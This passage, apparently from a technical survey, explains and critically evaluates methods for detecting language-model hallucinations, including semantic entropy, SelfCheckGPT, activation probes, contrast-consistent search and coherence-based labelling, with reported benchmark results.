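Farquhar and colleagues then group the ten samples by meaning, because comparing their wording would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Entailment has to hold both ways because "He was born in Paris" implies "He was born in France", but not the reverse. The program compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

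The score is the entropy of the groups:

$$SE=-\sum_{c}p_c\ln p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. The main version calculates $p_c$ from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, so it needs only the text of the answers, and it performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers ten times where the Eiffel Tower is, a question that Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* uses to illustrate varying answers. Eight samples mean "Paris" and two mean "Rome". The simpler version gives

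$$-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)=0.18+0.32=0.50\text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the maximum. Ten answers of "Paris" form one group with $p=1$, and since $\ln 1=0$ the score is 0. Ten answers of "Rome" also score 0.

That last case is the method's main limit. The formula doesn't account for whether an answer is true, so the method can't distinguish a false answer that the model gives every time (a repeated error) from a fact it has learned. It can only catch varying errors, where the false answer changes from sample to sample.

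Eight answers of "Rome" and two of "Paris" would also score 0.50, because semantic entropy describes the question and not any one answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) contrasts it with measures that compare a chosen answer with the other samples. When eight answers are "Paris" and two are "Rome", a "Paris" matches seven of the other nine answers and a "Rome" matches one. Semantic entropy gives both the same score, so it can show that a question is risky but can't identify the wrong answer.

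Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't imply the date, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Whether they count as the same answer depends on how much precision the user needs.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five question sets with six open models, making 30 combinations. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. A probe trained on 400 labelled questions from each set also scored 0.69, and it did worse when trained on questions from a different set. Asking the model whether its answer was true, with labelled examples in the prompt, scored 0.70.

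Longer texts need more steps, because two biographies of the same person can differ by covering different parts of their life. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. They calculated the entropy of each question's new answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions to score the claim. This score beat both of the simpler checks they tried. However, if a system withheld at least the most suspect fifth of the claims, its accuracy on the rest was slightly better when it judged claims by showing GPT-4 the new answers and asking whether the claim was true.

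### Where labels are still needed

Calculating semantic entropy does not require the correct answer. The entailment model used in the calculation was trained on labels, but those labels record whether one sentence implies another, not whether either is true.

Interpreting the score requires labels, as it does for any detector. Bouchard and Chauhan convert semantic entropy into a confidence score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. The Eiffel Tower example gets $1-0.50/2.30=0.78$, which doesn't mean that the answer has a 78% chance of being right. Bouchard and Chauhan also combine several scores in a weighted average, with weights tuned on graded answers. The combination usually outperforms the individual scores, and the best individual score varies a lot between datasets, so an operator has good reason to grade answers from the intended use.

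Labels can also influence a detector's design. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues chose the entailment model that gave the highest AUROC on training data. They also added a rule that gives a claim the maximum score if more than half of GPT-4's answers contain refusal phrases such as "unknown" or "not available". Without this rule, three matching refusals and the original claim would form two groups and score only 0.56, compared with a maximum of 1.39 for four answers. The rule is sensible because a claim looks doubtful if the model can't repeat it, but the researchers still had to decide that such claims deserve a flag.

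Measuring accuracy also requires labels. For the question sets, GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, so the AUROC of 0.79 depends on labels with the weaknesses described in the previous section. Farquhar and colleagues consider this score a lower bound on how well the method detects varying errors, because the labels also count repeated errors, which the method isn't designed to catch. They also argue that varying errors must be a main category of error, because semantic entropy beat a probe that could in principle catch both kinds. This second argument is weak, because the probe may have done worse only because it was simple and trained on 400 questions.

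### The cost of sampling

Semantic entropy needs ten extra answers for every answer it checks. Grouping them takes 9 comparisons if all ten agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison can take two entailment checks. Long texts require much more computation. The biography method generates 18 short answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in the test. SelfCheckGPT's passages average eight sentences, so checking a passage against 20 samples takes about 160 judge queries, in addition to generating the samples.

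Fewer than 20 samples may be enough. When Manakul and colleagues used 4 instead, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Scores based on token probabilities need no samples beyond the original answer, but many commercial services don't release the probabilities. Substituting another model's probabilities worked badly in the SelfCheckGPT tests, with a correlation of at most 0.36.

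More samples help detect errors that a model repeats often but not always. If a model gives a particular false answer with probability $q$, the chance that all $N$ samples repeat it is $q^N$. For $q=0.9$, three samples all agree on the false answer 73% of the time and ten samples 35% of the time. For $q=0.99$, ten samples still agree 90% of the time, so the extra samples usually fail to reveal the error.

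### How common repeated errors are

Farquhar said in a University of Oxford statement that the method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that repeated errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger. All four types of detector it tested, not all of which compare answers, struggled with repeated errors.

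Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, measured the difference on three sets of factual questions. They used two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with a masked answer and fill it in over many steps. Each model answered each question three times. If none of the three answers contained the reference answer, the question counted as a hallucination. The hallucination was a repeated error if at least two of the answers matched, and a varying error otherwise. For example, LLaDA made a repeated error when asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, answering "baseball" all three times when the reference answer is football.

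Disagreement between samples separated correct answers well from errors that varied between samples, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96. For repeated errors, the AUROCs were 0.34 to 0.55, which is about chance or worse. Scores could fall below 0.5 because a question counted as correct if any of its three answers was right, so some "correct" questions had more disagreement than the repeated errors.

Darshan and colleagues point out that this result is close to circular, since they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. They therefore kept the sorting but detected errors with two other measures of variation, one based on the words of the full responses and the other on their meaning. The gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but errors that varied were still easier to detect for every model and dataset.

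Those measures still used the same three responses that had sorted the errors. In a stricter test, LLaDA answered 50 questions from each dataset 18 times each. Darshan and colleagues used nine of the answers to each question to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap remained on two datasets, but on the third, PopQA, it was only 0.02 when answers were compared by meaning and 0.07 when they were compared by words. The evidence for a real difference is therefore good but not uniform, and the large gap in the raw numbers is mostly a result of the definition.

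The share of errors that repeat depends heavily on the model and on what counts as the same answer. The table gives the range across the three datasets, first counting two answers as the same if they share enough words, then if each entails the other.

| Model | Repeated errors, matching by words | Repeated errors, matching by entailment |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
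| Llama-3.1-8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |
| Dream | 16–30% | 7–20% |

So a detector that compares answers may miss most of a model's errors or only a small minority of them. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one example of a repeated error, Llama replied three times that there are several St George's Cathedrals and that it couldn't determine the religion of the one in question, which is hardly a hallucination. An automated recheck of LLaDA's 1,214 repeated errors found only six that were correct, so errors in answer matching explain few of that model's cases.

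Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. Of the 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream failed, LLaDA repeated an answer while Dream's answers varied on 181, and both models repeated themselves on only 67. When asked for Charles Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times and Dream gave three different wrong answers. Sampling a second model may therefore reveal uncertainty that the first model's samples don't show.

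Low scores can also have causes other than repeated errors. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy, AUROC | SelfCheckGPT, AUROC | Errors attributed to wrong knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 48% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 0.75 | 0.77 | 9% |
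| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.50 | 0.79 | 7% |
| ScientistQA (choosing between two scientists) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5% |

Tong and colleagues expect errors from wrong knowledge, where the model has learned something false, to be confident and consistent, and therefore hard for these methods to detect. But semantic entropy does far better on TriviaQA, where such errors are common, than on GSM8K, where they are rare. They cite SelfCheckGPT's score on GSM8K as support but don't explain why semantic entropy is at chance there. It may be because long worked solutions are hard to group by meaning. Tong and colleagues also warn that their error categories are not strictly comparable across benchmarks.

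### Changing the question instead of repeating it

A model may give the same false answer every time a question is worded one way, but answer correctly when it is worded another way. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use this to classify errors differently. They first audit 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They find that only 35% define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, while 40% include any factual error, 21% mean text that its source does not support, and 4% mean text that contradicts itself. Of the 91 papers, 23% at least partly distinguish detecting hallucinations from estimating a model's uncertainty.

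Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that hallucination and uncertainty should be kept apart, but only four said that their own work had done so. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model that lacks a piece of knowledge and a model that has it but misapplies it. Yet most of the papers that the audit counted as concluding that a model needs outside knowledge had never tested whether rephrasing the question would fix the error. Some of the audit's coding is unconvincing. For example, it lists SelfCheckGPT as having tested rephrasings, although that method draws all its samples from one prompt.

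The proposed test takes a question that the model got wrong and asks it again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings. None of these adds a hint. There are three possible outcomes:

- If any version gets the right answer, the error is one that rephrasing corrects, which the paper calls a "semantic illusion".
- If no version gets the right answer and the model never expresses doubt, the paper calls the error a "confabulation".
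- If no version gets the right answer but the model expresses doubt at least once, the result is "expressed uncertainty", which the paper does not count as a hallucination.

Farquhar and colleagues also use the word "confabulation", but for an error that varies when the model answers the same prompt again. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. An error can fit one meaning without fitting the other. If a model gives a different wrong birthday for every paraphrase, the error varies and no rephrasing corrects it. If it answers "Rome" ten times to one wording and, correctly, "Paris" to another, the error is repeated but rephrasing corrects it.

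The sorting still needs a reference answer. Without one, an operator can see that the answers changed between wordings but not whether any of them was right. A detector could still use the change as a warning and catch some repeated errors that resampling misses. But picking the most common answer would be a poor way to correct them, because among errors that some rephrasing corrects, the typical question got the right answer on only 17% of paraphrases with Gemma 3 12B and 13% with Llama 3.1 8B.

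Kim, Gal and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on these two models, using questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They sorted the errors twice, once with only instructions that asked for an answer and once with an added instruction that allowed "I don't know". The table gives the share of wrong answers in each category and the average results for the seven uncertainty-based detectors.

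| | No rephrasing corrects | Some rephrasing corrects | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Average detector score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Share of wrong answers, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Average detector score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

When the model could answer "I don't know", most of the errors that no rephrasing corrects became expressions of uncertainty. The model asserted the remaining 4% in every version of the question, and the detectors missed half of them. The detectors saw only the original question, so the rise in their miss rate from 34% to 50% seems to come from the new sorting of errors, not from a change in how the detectors worked.

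The miss rates vary widely between detectors, with a standard deviation of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the 50% average is rough. A miss rate also means little without a false-positive rate. Over all the methods, errors that no rephrasing corrects were 6% less likely to be detected than errors that some rephrasing corrects. With answer-only instructions, however, the seven detectors missed a slightly smaller share of the errors that no rephrasing corrects.

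Kim, Gal and colleagues treat the high scores for expressed uncertainty as a failure, because they don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination. This is too harsh, because a question goes into that category if the model expresses doubt in any one of the many versions. The answer the detector saw may therefore have been a confident falsehood, and flagging it would be correct by the usual definition of hallucination.

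Correction worked much better when the model could answer correctly under some wording of the question. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of such errors after detecting them, but at most 4% of persistent errors, which no rephrasing corrects. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that relied on the wording of the answer were the worst at detecting persistent errors. Those that used the model's internal activations were the best, and they detected persistent errors more often than errors that some rephrasing corrects.

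## Detectors that read a model's internal states

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. The model passes each token through a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers for that token. In Llama 2 7B, for example, each of the 32 layers produces 4,096 numbers per token. The last layer's list determines the probabilities for the next token, but any of the lists may contain information that doesn't appear in the answer.

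A probe takes such a list as its input, and the simplest kind computes

$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. To train it, a researcher runs the model over many labelled statements, records $\mathbf{h}$ for each one, and adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for one label and close to 0 for the other. The language model itself doesn't change. If $\mathbf{h}$ had only two entries, $(2, 1)$, and training had produced $\mathbf{w}=(1,-0.5)$ and $b=-0.5$, then $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b$ would be 1 and $p$ would be 0.73.

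Probes add almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway and one pass is enough. They require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly test them on open models. A probe learns whatever pattern best separates the two sets of examples, which may not be the pattern the researcher intended.

### Probes trained on labels

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe on 6,084 short statements about six topics. For five topics, the labels came from published tables, such as a list of chemical elements and a Forbes list of companies. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true according to the table, and replacing the 1 with a value from another row gives a false statement. For the sixth, ChatGPT supplied well-known scientific facts and their opposites. Two people checked these, and Azaria and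 Mitchell dropped 48 that either checker questioned.

They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning which facts about a topic are true. Its average accuracy was 71% on activations from OPT-6.7B and 83% on those from Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give 50%. With Llama 2 it reached 92% on cities but only 69% on chemical elements. These results are for the best of five layers. The best layer differed between the two models, so an operator would need labelled statements to choose one.

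The probe did worse on sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself. Three people labelled 245 of these using web searches. With the usual threshold of 0.5, no layer gave an accuracy above 64%. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the labelled sentences to choose a better threshold, accuracy on the rest reached 71%, with an average threshold of 0.88. GPT-4 got 84% of the full set right when asked which sentences were true. The human labels were also open to dispute. All three judges marked as false the claim that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, though Azaria and Mitchell point out that this is true in winter.

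More recent probes work on long answers and flag errors while the model is still writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers, then had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the entities and search the web for each. Claude labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated. A real person who has left little trace on the web could therefore be counted as hallucinated.

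The probe gives every token $i$ a score $p_i$. An entity usually covers several tokens, and the error may be in just one of them. In "born in 2002", for example, only the final "02" may be wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$L=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \ell\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label $y$, $s$ runs over the entities, and $w_i$ gives tokens inside an entity ten times the weight of other tokens. For an invented entity, the first part penalizes a low score on any token, while the second applies a large penalty only if no token scores high. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns roughly where the errors are and then concentrates on the most informative tokens.

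Obeso and colleagues also tested a stronger version, in which they trained the probe together with adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the language model. Adapters can change what the model writes, so the training needs a further penalty to keep the output close to the original. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B. None of the probes' training examples came from HealthBench, a set of medical questions, or from MATH.

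| Test set | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, probe with adapters | Hallucinations caught by probe with adapters, at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

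These are large improvements on long text, but they are not enough for a warning that users could rely on. If one entity in ten were invented, and a detector caught 72% of the invented ones and wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones, only 44% of its flags would be correct. Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop a model in mid-answer and have it decline. On SimpleQA, this raised accuracy on the questions that the model still answered, but a meaningful cut in hallucinations also lost about half of the correct answers. The method isn't designed to catch false relations between real entities, such as a scientist credited with someone else's discovery.

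The labels limit how much the scores can show. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test with planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly labelled 16% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. If those rates held in text where a fifth of the entities were invented, only 56% of the entities labelled hallucinated would really be invented, even though 83% of all labels would be right. Claude labelled both the training answers and the long-form test answers, so a probe could raise its score by reproducing Claude's mistakes. The MATH result is harder to explain this way, because a mathematics problem has a fixed answer.

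### Contrast-consistent search

Labels are hardest to get when people can't judge the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It starts from a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model processes both texts, and the program records the activations for each. From these it subtracts the average over all texts with the same ending, since otherwise the probe could simply learn to tell "Yes" from "No". The probe then gives the first text a probability $p^+$ of being true and the second a probability $p^-$. Training minimises the average over all questions of

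$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\big[p^+-(1-p^-)\big]^2+\min\{p^+,p^-\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. On its own, it would allow a probe to answer 0.5 to everything. The second term rules this out, because it adds 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5 and disappears only when one of them is zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01+0.04=0.05$. The answer to the question is "yes" if the average

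$$\tilde p=\tfrac12\big(p^++1-p^-\big)$$

is above 0.5. In this case it is 0.85, so cats are mammals.

Swapping $p^+$ and $p^-$ for every question leaves the loss at 0.05, because neither the first term, which equals $(p^++p^--1)^2$, nor the minimum depends on their order. But $\tilde p$ becomes $1-\tilde p$, or 0.15, so the answer to whether cats are mammals changes from yes to no. Since both versions have the same loss, training can't determine which is right, and someone still has to specify which end of the scale means "true".

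A linear probe can swap its "true" and "false" ends by reversing the signs of $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$, which turns each probability $p$ into $1-p$. The loss stays the same if each pair of probabilities sums to one, and otherwise changes slightly. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss drops from 0.05 to 0.02. This drop comes from the loss's bias toward low probabilities and is unrelated to truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) uses a corrected loss without this bias.

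In their experiments, Burns and colleagues calculated accuracy for both ways of naming the ends and kept the higher figure, which requires an answer key, though only a small one. If the better labelling is right 71% of the time, a majority vote over three independently chosen labelled questions would pick it 80% of the time, and more questions would do better. They also suggest a way to name the ends without labels. If the probe puts two statements at opposite ends, one should be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" should make a false statement. Whichever end the joint statement lands at is then named "false". This works only if the model represents "and" properly and the probe has actually found truth.

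Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and balancing its answers between the two options. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. A simpler method, which takes the direction in which the activations of the two texts differ most across questions, reached 70.1% without the consistency conditions, so those conditions may not explain much of CCS's success.

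### Other features that pass the same test

The loss measures only whether the probe's answers are consistent and confident, and many properties of a question besides its correct answer meet both conditions. The next table gives $p^+$ and $p^-$ for four possible probes on three questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Probe for truth | Probe for falsehood | Probe for a common belief | Probe for questions that begin with "Is" |
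|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon with the naked eye? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| CCS loss | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four have a perfect loss. Only the first gets every answer right, though the second would too if its true and false labels were swapped. The third gets the Great Wall wrong because it follows a popular myth, and swapping its labels would make the other two answers wrong instead. The fourth responds to the wording and carries no information about cats.

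Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove this in general. For any feature $h$ that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, a probe with $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ makes both terms zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can represent it. Which feature the probe learns depends on what is easiest to find in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar point about CCS's subtraction step, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, their endings, but leaves a next most prominent difference that need not be knowledge.

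Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had Chinchilla-70B process film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods could tell positive reviews from negative ones without these words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%. Many CCS runs instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word.

In a less artificial version, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues told the model that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, again choosing at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and mostly did not track the review's sentiment. This was rather likely, because the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the same word appeared twice. The experiment shows that CCS did not find the feature it was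 meant to find, but does not establish which feature it found instead.

In a third version, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. She had not yet given an opinion on the text the probe had to classify. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed from the rest only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The simpler unsupervised methods mostly got the companies right, so this failure was more specific to CCS. Probes trained on labels worked well in all of these experiments, which suggests that the information was present and that the failures came from how the unsupervised methods searched for it.

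Farquhar, Varma and colleagues expect stricter consistency conditions to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe can help a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. They say Levinstein and Herrmann reached a similar conclusion earlier in 2023, in *Still no lie detector for language models*. Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a method will find the truth.

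### Labelling by internal coherence

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues, applies the idea of consistency to a model's labels instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from one another. A version for large datasets has four steps:

1. The pretrained model labels every example. If some of the labels contradict one another, the program replaces them with the most probable combination that doesn't.
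2. The program divides the examples at random into several groups, keeping examples that could contradict one another in the same group.
3. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the other groups, has the resulting model relabel this group, and resolves any new contradictions.
4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

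Suppose two of the examples are "Ann is older than Bob" and "Bob is older than Ann". If the model labels both as true, the program has to change at least one. If a label is inconsistent with the others, a model trained on the others will tend to reverse it in step 3. The first labels come from the pretrained model, which has learned from human writing how people use words such as "true" and "false", so the method doesn't start, as CCS does, with two ends and no indication of which one means "true".

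*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several others, including debate between models, have matched the performance of fine-tuning on ground-truth labels. CCS, by contrast, fell 12 points short of a labelled probe. To explain why these methods work, the paper defines coherence as the joint likelihood that the pretrained model assigns to a whole set of answers. It proves that a model can improve itself by choosing the most coherent answers when its prior closely approximates the process that generated the data.

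That condition is the method's weak point. If the training text mostly repeats a myth, the myth may be the most coherent answer. Labels based on what people commonly say can be free of contradictions, and a model could learn to predict them from one another. The 2026 paper describes the full training pipeline as semi-supervised, even though the coherence step uses no labels. The method therefore replaces a developer's labels with whatever standard the model learned from pretraining text that the developer chose.

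### Scientist QA

Errors are especially hard to detect when the model knows the relevant facts but doesn't use them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a 2,925-question test for such cases, called Scientist QA. They took pairs of scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write a description that fits both, followed by a fact that rules one of them out. A question of this kind might ask a model to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, given a description of a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. Special relativity is strongly associated with Einstein, so the model may pick him despite the "not".

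Each question comes with two simpler ones that test the decisive facts separately. Hu and colleagues call these "probes", but they are ordinary questions that don't involve the model's activations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, answered both correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of its errors.

Hu and colleagues then ran eight detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. One, SAPLMA, is Azaria and Mitchell's probe. MiniCheck, which checks claims against documents, received the scientists' full profiles. Its contrastive version compares the two candidates.

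| Detector | What it uses | AUROC, all questions | AUROC, questions where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Aiersilan-style probe | Activations | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| ICR Probe | Activations | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| SeSE | Uncertainty | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MiniCheck, one-sided | True profiles | 0.81 | 0.72 |
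| MiniCheck, contrastive | True profiles | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The probes did a little better than most of the uncertainty methods, and both did far worse than the contrastive checker. But as Hu and colleagues point out, the checker's 0.99 isn't directly comparable with the other scores. Llama had to answer from memory, and the probes used only its internal states. The checker was given the profiles Hu and colleagues had built the questions from, so it compared each answer with the source of the answer key.

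Anyone who had those profiles could also give them to the model before it answered, which would leave few errors to detect. When Hu and colleagues did this with eight configurations of larger models, six made no errors, and the worst error rate fell from 37% to 3.4%. The checker performs less well outside this setting. Tong and colleagues report that the contrastive version has an AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA but only 0.51 on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and 0.53 on DROP, both close to guessing.

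### Do probes carry over to new topics?

Azaria and Mitchell's probe worked on topics it wasn't trained on, though its test sentences followed similar templates to its training sentences. CCS probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy on Burns and colleagues' other datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately. Obeso and colleagues' probes kept their accuracy on medical answers and even worked on mathematics. But probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC on long answers about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples didn't close the gap.

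Preiß's (2025) master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, had less success. It explored 130 variations of a probe that combines information from several layers. The chosen designs worked on the benchmark they were trained on, with an F1 of up to 0.82 on HaluEval, but failed to carry over to other benchmarks. Training on two benchmarks in turn, or freezing the weights given to the layers, helped only in some cases.

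Tong and colleagues kept the form of the question the same but changed its subject. They trained detectors on Scientist QA, then applied them unchanged to questions about pairs of athletes, musicians and buildings. The three probes scored 0.56, 0.61 and 0.75, while the team's own method scored 0.93. That method blanks out key phrases in the question, measures how the model's preference between the two candidate answers shifts, then removes an influential phrase and repeats the measurement. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns these shifts into a score. The method scored only 0.79 on the full set of Scientist QA questions, so the new questions may have been easier for it. It also needs a second candidate answer, which an ordinary question doesn't supply.

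So a good score on one dataset is weak evidence about another.

### Truth, recall or common opinion

Even a probe that generalizes well may be detecting something that only correlates with truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that a model's internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If so, a probe detects whether the model is drawing on something it has learned. It would flag an invented birthday but could miss a false answer that the model recalls as readily as a true one.

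An experiment by Obeso and colleagues fits this view. They had each model read answers written by other models and applied its probe to the resulting activations. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on the model's own answers, so the probes can't have depended mainly on the internal states of the model that wrote the answer. Probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did worse on text written by larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a large model's correct details. The probe would then have difficulty distinguishing true statements the small model hasn't learned from invented ones.

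The Scientist QA results also fit this interpretation, because the probes did badly on errors that seem to come from strong associations. The TriviaQA results are evidence against it. Tong and colleagues attribute 48% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors on TriviaQA to wrong knowledge, which a recall detector should miss, yet two of the three probes had AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.87, well above semantic entropy's 0.71.

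Some probes may detect how likely the model is to succeed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model's final answer would be correct. The probes had some success even before the model had written anything, when there was no statement whose truth they could detect. They needed fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer. Setting the most important 1% to zero in an early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75% to 37%, but changed its accuracy on two sets of factual questions by less than four points. These activations therefore seem to matter much more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

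It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks common opinion. Azaria and Mitchell's probe gave "The Earth is flat" a 3% chance of being true, although the sentence probably appears several times in the language model's training data, so the probe was evidently not just responding to familiar wording. But nearly everyone who writes about the shape of the Earth says it is round, so a probe for common opinion would have given the same answer. The same is true of most of the statements used to train the probe, because few people dispute atomic numbers or the location of a company's headquarters.

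TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, is a better test. On Chinchilla-70B, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found that the unsupervised methods had poor accuracy with a plain prompt and did better when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid popular myths. A probe that detected truth shouldn't depend on this instruction. Probes trained on labels could learn to distinguish truth from common opinion using examples where the two differ, provided that someone labels those examples correctly. That is easy for the claim about the Great Wall, but on a political or moral dispute the labellers would first have to agree on which side is the misconception.

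## Training a detector against a generator that tries to fool it

Probes and text classifiers usually learn from labelled errors, which are slow and expensive to collect. A developer can get them faster by telling a language model to write false answers, because those answers can be labelled false from the instruction alone. If the model is also rewarded when the detector fails to catch its false answers, the errors should become harder to spot as the detector improves.

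### What a discriminator learns

This kind of contest comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other, which they compared to counterfeiters and the police. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that a sample $x$ came from the training data and not from the generator. The generator learns to raise this estimate for its own samples. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator for a given generator is

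$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

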